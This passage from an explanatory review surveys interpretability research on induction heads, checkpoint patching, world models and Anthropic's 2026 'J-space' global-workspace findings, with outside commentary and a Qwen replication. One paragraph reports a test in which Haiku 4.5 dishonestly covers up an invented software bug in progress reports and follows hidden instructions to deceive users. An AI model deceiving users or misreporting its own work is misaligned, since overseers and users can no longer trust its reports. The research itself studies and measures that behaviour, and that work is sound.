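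Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) challenged that idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one model, they excluded a token from the loss if copying from an earlier repeat would have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens and removed most of the training signal for copying. They tested both models on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

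| | Ordinary training | Copying discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens (step 5,000) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tasks that need a new answer (step 19,900) | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The second model copied badly but learned from examples about as well as the ordinary model, and better when neither could pick the answer out of the prompt. It began learning from examples at about the same point in training, without the usual abrupt change. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied as well as the ordinary model, so less training can't explain the second model's poor copying.

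The experiment shows that the abrupt change isn't a necessary step, but it doesn't show that few-shot learning can develop without any induction heads, because the second model still had some, though fewer and weaker ones. The main results come from one random seed for each kind of training.

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried the opposite by mixing short random sequences and their exact repeats into the training text of models with up to a billion weights. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot performance didn't consistently improve. When they removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop in performance. These models had less active induction heads but depended on them more, which Sabry and Belz describe as the heads being more "load-bearing". The activity of a structure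 is therefore a poor guide to how much a model depends on it.

Induction heads matter a lot when the task really is to continue a pattern. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance on made-up token sequences. A 3-billion-weight model did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference to any of the three models.

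### Patching an earlier checkpoint

The induction-head studies mostly remove something from a finished model, but Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) added something to an unfinished one in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds per size.

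They looked at four simple tasks:

- copying the last item of a repeated string;
- completing a word that occurred earlier, such as "tion" after "atten";
- giving the next entry in a numbered list;
- working out that if John and Mary are together and John hands something over, Mary receives it.

Each task consisted of one prompt, and a model counted as having the ability if its most probable next token at the end of training was right. All ten runs learned copying at 160 million and 410 million weights, while some smaller models never did. Larger models also tended to learn the tasks earlier. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints.

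To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues separated the two things that an attention head does. Its pattern, S, fixes how much each token draws on every earlier token. Its content, V, is the information that gets passed along. The head's output is their product:

output = S × V.

They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint just after the jump and recorded each head's pattern S′. Then they computed S′ × V in the checkpoint just before the jump, using that checkpoint's own V and leaving every weight unchanged. They patched each head separately first, then patched the 16 heads with the largest effects together.

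With the patched patterns, the earlier checkpoint could do the task and recovered most of the jump in probability. Patching fewer heads had a weaker effect. Copying required both a head that had learned to look at the previous token and one that had learned to look at the token to be copied.

This is good evidence of use and timing. It also locates the missing part quite precisely, because the older checkpoint evidently had the other parts it needed and only attended to the wrong positions. The ability was therefore latent in the elicitation sense.

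But the researchers chose the 16 heads for their effect on the same prompt they used to demonstrate the result, which biases the result towards a large effect. In the 410-million-weight models, the top 16 heads for two different copying prompts shared about six on average, compared with between one and two expected by chance. So part of the structure is general, and part may be specific to the prompt. The researchers did not test whether removing the heads from the later model would ruin the copying ability but leave others intact.

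Later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so a fairly gradual rise could look abrupt. Different prompts for the same task also jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would rise more smoothly.

Experiments on artificial tasks help explain the delay. In one, a small network had to predict each of 16 bits from three particular bits in an earlier row. Its loss stayed flat and then fell in steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two heads had jointly found the right three bits for one position. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the correct bits from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once. On another task, which had very long inputs, networks made no progress in 10,000 training steps without this help.

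More heads generally made learning easier, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. That would explain why larger models acquire such abilities earlier and more reliably, and why the outcome of a single run depends partly on its seed. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds above a billion weights or for more complex abilities.

### Boards, maps and orbits

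A world model is a larger structure than a copying rule, and a partial world model can look complete. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues used probes on the activity of Othello-GPT, the Othello network described earlier, to determine whether each square was empty, black or white. They then edited the activity until the probes indicated a different board. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

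That gives evidence that the network uses the board, beyond showing that a probe can read it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an edit large enough to change what a probe reads may also change other things the network relies on. If the board is only a "bag of heuristics", it also falls short on compression, much like the stored table of sums.

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed that a network can predict very well without having learned an accurate map. They trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and a probe could usually read off the current intersection. Two routes that end at the same intersection should allow the same continuations, but the networks often treated them differently. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' answers, it contained streets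 that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. Networks trained on efficient routes also failed much more often when forced to take detours.

Vafa and colleagues made a similar point about physics in 2025. A network learned to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. They then trained it further to state the force acting on a planet. The formula that best described its answers looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems.

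Neither study rules out accurate world models in large language models, since both used networks trained on narrow data. But they add to the ladder the requirement that the parts of a world model fit together. Finding the taxi's location with a probe isn't enough to show that the network has a map. The network must also make the same predictions whichever route the taxi took to a place. The further training on forces tests generalisation, another of Krakauer and colleagues' conditions.

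### Phase transitions seen from outside

Some researchers claim a reorganisation without looking inside the network. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a network with 3.6 million weights to write Shakespeare one letter at a time, using five random seeds. Around steps 230 to 250, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply, but the loss showed no sudden change.

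Hong and Hong's main measure is dispersion, which they calculate by counting correct or incorrect words in windows of 21 words and dividing the variance of the count by its average. Independent random events would give a value of 1, and a lower value suggests regularity. The dispersion of correct words fell from near 1 to below 1, while that of incorrect words rose. Hong and Hong interpret this "flip" as a sign of internal reorganisation.

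Simple arithmetic can produce the same flip. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect. If each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the count of correct words has an average of 21p and a variance of 21p(1 − p). The dispersion is therefore

1 − p for correct words, and p for incorrect words.

As p rises from 10% to 90%, the first falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This flip would happen in any model that gradually learned to spell. The formula explains the brief reversal around step 250 only if spelling got worse for a while, which would fit the peak in misspelled words.

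The sudden increase in word length may well be real, but the experiment meets none of the standards of evidence for a new internal structure. It shows when the behaviour changed but doesn't identify any internal structure that could have formed at the same time. Hong and Hong list the link between their statistics and the network's internals as an open question.

### Comparing the insides of two models

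None of these studies identifies a structure that a current commercial model has and its predecessor lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private, so outsiders can't probe these models or remove parts of them. Anthropic could run its concept-injection test on nine Claude models because it holds their weights.

Researchers can compare the internals of open models, but head 5 in layer 12 of one model, for example, has no natural counterpart in another, even if the two differ only in their random seeds. They can give every head in both models the same test, such as a repeated random sequence, and then remove the heads that score well, but this finds only the structures they thought to look for.

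Heads with similar induction scores can also differ in how much their removal affects the model. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) applies one method to eight small open models. Each had a head with a high induction score, between 0.87 and 0.98, but removing that head had a clear effect in only some of the models and a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the other main component of the same layer, which processes each token separately, did as much harm or more. Yin and Steinhardt likewise found similar induction scores in small and large models, although removing the heads had different effects.

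Induction heads are also harder to interpret as evidence when models differ in design. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. They copied better than standard models of the same size, but in one test the rest of the network contained only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models. Someone who counted induction heads would wrongly conclude that the new models had lost the ability to copy. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that models that gained layers during training, or that reused the same layers several times, depended more on induction heads than a standard model did, but all of them used both induction heads and function vector heads.

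Crosscoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, can be used to look for new structures without naming them in advance. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features from the activity of two models, so researchers can see which features are active in both and which in only one. The results are easiest to interpret when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. Even then, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found in 2025 that a common way of training crosscoders could label shared features as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Researchers therefore still have to test a feature that seems new by changing or removing it.

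Chance in training also affects this comparison. Suppose a structure forms in half of all training runs of both the older and the newer design. Someone who examines one model of each has a 25% chance of finding it only in the newer one, and might announce that it had emerged. With ten runs of each, the chance of finding it in all ten newer models and none of the older ones is about one in a million. Pythia's ten seeds per size make such a test possible for small models.

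## Has a shared internal workspace emerged in language models?

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, who have access to Claude's weights, reported a structure much larger than an induction head. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Claude keeps a small set of concepts in a shared format that many parts of the network can use, while most of its processing happens outside that set. The paper provides good evidence that recent Claude models contain something of this kind, but much less evidence about whether it is new.

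### Global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised systems, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A little information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the systems can read it, and the person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The theory is an account of consciousness in people, but Gurnee and colleagues test only for similar functions in a model and take no position on whether it has experiences.

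### The Jacobian lens

At each token, a model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, a fixed table of weights, W_U, turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the middle layers, the numbers have no obvious meaning. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates them into words by measuring what they tend to make the model output.

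It starts from a tiny change to one number at one layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final list, both at the same token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records how much each final number moves for each number nudged. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over token positions and over a thousand prompts resembling the training text:

J = average of (change in the final list / change in the list at this layer).

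Multiplying W_U by J gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction at that layer. Suppose that increasing one number at that layer by 0.01 raises the later score of "spider" by 0.03 in one prompt, 0.01 in a second and 0.02 in a third. The score rises by an average of 2 per unit of increase, so the corresponding entry in the direction for "spider" is 2. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the increase's general tendency to make the model say the word.

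To read a layer, the researchers compare its activity with all these directions and list the best-matching words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W_U directly, which works well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two on the base version of Google's small Gemma 3 4B, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The comparison used one prompt, and nobody changed the activity to see whether the answer changed.

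The vocabulary has more tokens than the list has numbers, so any activity could be built from J-lens directions in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activity patterns formed by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually no more than 25. They arrived at 25 by adding directions until the next one explained no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

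The researchers can also use the directions to edit the activity. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of the activity lies along each direction, say 5 and 0.5, and exchange the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activity unchanged.

### Reporting and holding a concept in mind

Most of the tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers swapped in the direction for "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". This result alone proves little, because they had chosen the directions for their effect on what the model says.

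A better test is whether the J-space matters more than other activity carrying the same concept. They derived patterns for concepts without using the J-lens, split each pattern into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped the parts separately at equal strength. They later did much the same for questions that need an unspoken intermediate step:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed as predicted |
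|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the pattern | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part typically made up 6% to 7% of the pattern in the naming test and 10% to 15% in the reasoning test, but it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest of the pattern works mainly by putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers.

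A workspace should also respond to instructions. When the model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first in the J-lens readout across several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. Without such an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than not mentioning it at all.

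Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This weakens the evidence of control, because some of the model's apparent response to the instruction may be a reaction to the word itself.

### Silent reasoning and reuse

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider before it can answer 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside Sonnet changed its answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal was named in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

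The direction for "spider" might partly encode "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without changing any intermediate step. To check, the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers. The animal swap worked at layers about 17% earlier, as expected if the model identifies the animal before the number of legs.

Planning gave a similar result. After "The soldier marched into the night", the J-lens showed "fight" as the upcoming rhyme, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Swapping in "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 appeared in successively later layers.

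If the workspace is shared, one representation should serve many tasks. Swapping the representation of "France" for that of "China" changed answers about the capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the right new answer in only 76, or 40%. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words poorly, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or represents them in a form that the J-lens doesn't detect. These results are decent evidence that the model reuses some representations across tasks, but they are not general enough to establish that the whole network shares a format.

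### Swapping Spanish for French

The most informative test gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read the question about the passage, and tried several tasks:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
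| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, so from the readout alone one might have concluded that they all used it. Across eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language changed on essentially every trial, while its writing and its detection of the odd sentence hardly changed. The model evidently has another way of using the language of a text when it writes.

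In another test, the model continued a passage with fixed-width lines. No numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use the count without the J-space, but the count enters the J-space when the model needs it to answer a question.

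The researchers also deleted the ten most active J-space directions at every token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. The strongest version of this deletion reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the model still wrote fluently, though it was less able to track what a passage was about.

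Among the fourteen tasks, performance hardly dropped on MMLU, judging a text's mood or finding an answer in a passage. On translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets, it fell well below Haiku's. Performance on maths word problems dropped less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it then had to hold fewer intermediate results internally.

These results don't divide neatly into automatic tasks and tasks that need flexible thought. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the things that can bypass the J-space, yet the TriviaQA quiz was among the tasks on which performance fell sharply. They suggest one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need the J-space, but then it would be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass it. They also admit they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will need it.

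### Base and post-trained models

Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its own base model. In one prompt, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and says the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was reading that sentence, the J-lens showed "safely" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe" and "WARNING" for the overdose. For the base model, it showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses, even though the two models later gave similar replies. In nine prompts that mentioned a death in passing, words such as "sorry" and "grief" ranked higher in the post-trained model than in the base model during the user's message.

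Post-training also seems to add reactions to the model's own behaviour. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-lens, much more than in the base model. The model still argued for the rejected option 88% of the time.

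Another experiment told both models not to think of something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while they copied a sentence. Both copied it perfectly, and in nearly every trial the forbidden concept reached the top five words in the J-lens. Over 40 concepts, other words appeared there too:

| Word in the J-lens's top five | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 93% | 17% |
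| "damn" | 82% | 30% |

Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think *about* the concept. The post-trained model may be noticing its own failure and reacting to it, but Gurnee and colleagues call this reading tentative, and more speculative than their interpretations of the other results, because they haven't shown that the failure causes the words. The instruction to suppress the concept might be enough to produce them. Suppression almost always failed, so there were hardly any successes for comparison. If "damn" appeared just as often when a model had kept the concept out of its J-space, the self-monitoring explanation would be wrong.

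Further training can change what is in the J-space and so affect behaviour. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to write a progress report. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 is the most dishonest. Removing the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, while the untrained model stayed at 0.25. In a second test, which involved hidden instructions to deceive users, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the gain.

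### What is missing from the comparison with the brain

Anthropic invited three responses and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the brain-based version of the theory, so they have a stake in its success. They call the finding a landmark, but list several differences from the brain.

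In people, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden, all-or-nothing jump in brain activity. Dehaene and Naccache objected that an early draft by Gurnee and colleagues hadn't shown ignition in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then tested sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", ending each with a blend of the input numbers for two countries. In early layers, the model's activity matched the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, although Dehaene and Naccache still say that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated.

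They also thought that 25 concepts was a lot, given that human working memory usually holds three or four. A later experiment with lists suggests that the J-space holds fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had read were in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the J-space by the time the model had read the first few. The J-space was apparently holding the category "animal", spread over many words.

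Another difference is that brain activity can circulate and sustain itself, while a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes information through its layers once for each token. The commentators accept that a transformer's many layers and its use of its own output as input may partly make up for this. Claude also has no body or lasting memory of events, and the J-space consists of patterns in ordinary units rather than dedicated cells.

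### A set of concepts or one workspace?

Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long of Eleos AI Research, with Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, distinguish three increasingly strong versions of the claim. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger version is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms controlling what enters and what effects it has. The strongest adds the rest of the theory, in which specialised modules all receive whatever enters the workspace.

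Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the weakest version of the workspace claim and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for a single stream. The J-lens picks out anything that makes words more likely, so it would find both concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for fiction even if each affected the model's output through separate machinery. It would also tend to find directions with large effects inside the network, so the wide influence of the directions it finds isn't independent proof of a shared system.

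Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence of shared machinery. They identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that most strongly and faithfully copy J-space content from one token to another. Removing these heads cut the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%, while removing the same number of random heads did not lower it. Butlin and colleagues would want to see heads that carry the J-space more completely, since average scores could hide heads that copy only fragments of it. Gurnee and colleagues also haven't identified what determines which concepts enter the J-space, and they found no clearly separate modules.

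### A partial replication on Qwen

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, tried the method on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. He reports that they replicated the core claims, but the individual results are mixed:

| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive |
| Holding a concept in mind on instruction | Moderate success |
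| A distinct band of workspace layers | Similar, but less clean |
| Intermediate words in another language | Replicated, including the swaps |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the final answer always worked better |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

The two-step result leaves open a simpler explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general sense of "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without first identifying the country as France. Swapping "France" would then change the answer only because the direction for "France" resembles the one for "Paris". Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, where swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer in the relevant layers. He suspects the questions used with Qwen were too easy. The failures on rhyme and arithmetic could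 come from mistakes in the experiment or from a weaker model.

Nanda was already inclined to expect such a working memory, and he finds the evidence for it in Claude overwhelming. But the tests of silent reasoning, which impressed him most in the original paper, mostly failed to reproduce on Qwen. The replication is therefore stronger evidence that the J-lens can read and change concepts in another company's model than that the model has a workspace for reasoning. Nanda also doesn't feel qualified to judge whether the comparison with the brain is justified.

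His team did find something that was not in the original paper. When a sentence was ambiguous, the J-lens showed single Chinese tokens from Qwen's vocabulary that stand for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". When the team pushed the model's activity away from these tokens, the model was less likely to recognise the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". This preliminary result suggests that the J-space can contain something like a step the model is about to take, as well as the things it is reasoning about.

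### Is the workspace new?

The J-space in Sonnet 4.5 meets the standards applied earlier to induction heads, because researchers can read it, the model uses it, and some tasks depend on it. Training must have produced it, since nobody designed it. The base model's readouts suggest that predicting text is enough to produce the J-space and that post-training mainly changes what it contains. Gurnee and colleagues go further and call the J-space "load-bearing" in the base model, but the comparisons described above only read the base model's activity. Swapping and removing directions in the base model would be a stronger test of that claim.

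These results don't show that recent models have a workspace and earlier ones lack it. The main tests cover Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5, with some work on Opus 4.6, and all four came out within about six months of each other. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know when in pre-training the structure forms, whether it forms gradually or abruptly, or how it changes with model size. Haiku had a lower success rate in the two-step swaps, and larger models more often held a concept in mind when told to. Both findings suggest that size may matter, but a swap may also fail because the J-lens fits a smaller model less well.

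Some evidence points to an older origin. *J-Space* notes that Anthropic had earlier traced hidden multi-step reasoning and the planning of rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Two of the functions now credited to the workspace therefore predate the 4.5 models, though the earlier work used a different method and doesn't establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku had a J-space.

A direct comparison would take fairly little compute for open models. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand prompts, but Nanda reports that ten work almost as well. His team used four prompts to build a J-lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights in about an hour on eight chips, though they didn't check it thoroughly. Researchers could build J-lenses for older open models and for Pythia's saved checkpoints, with several random seeds at each size, and then repeat the swaps and removals.

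Researchers comparing models would have to choose questions that every model can answer without writing out its steps. If an older model can't say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, it may lack a workspace or may just not know the answer, and swapping "spider" for "ant" won't show which.
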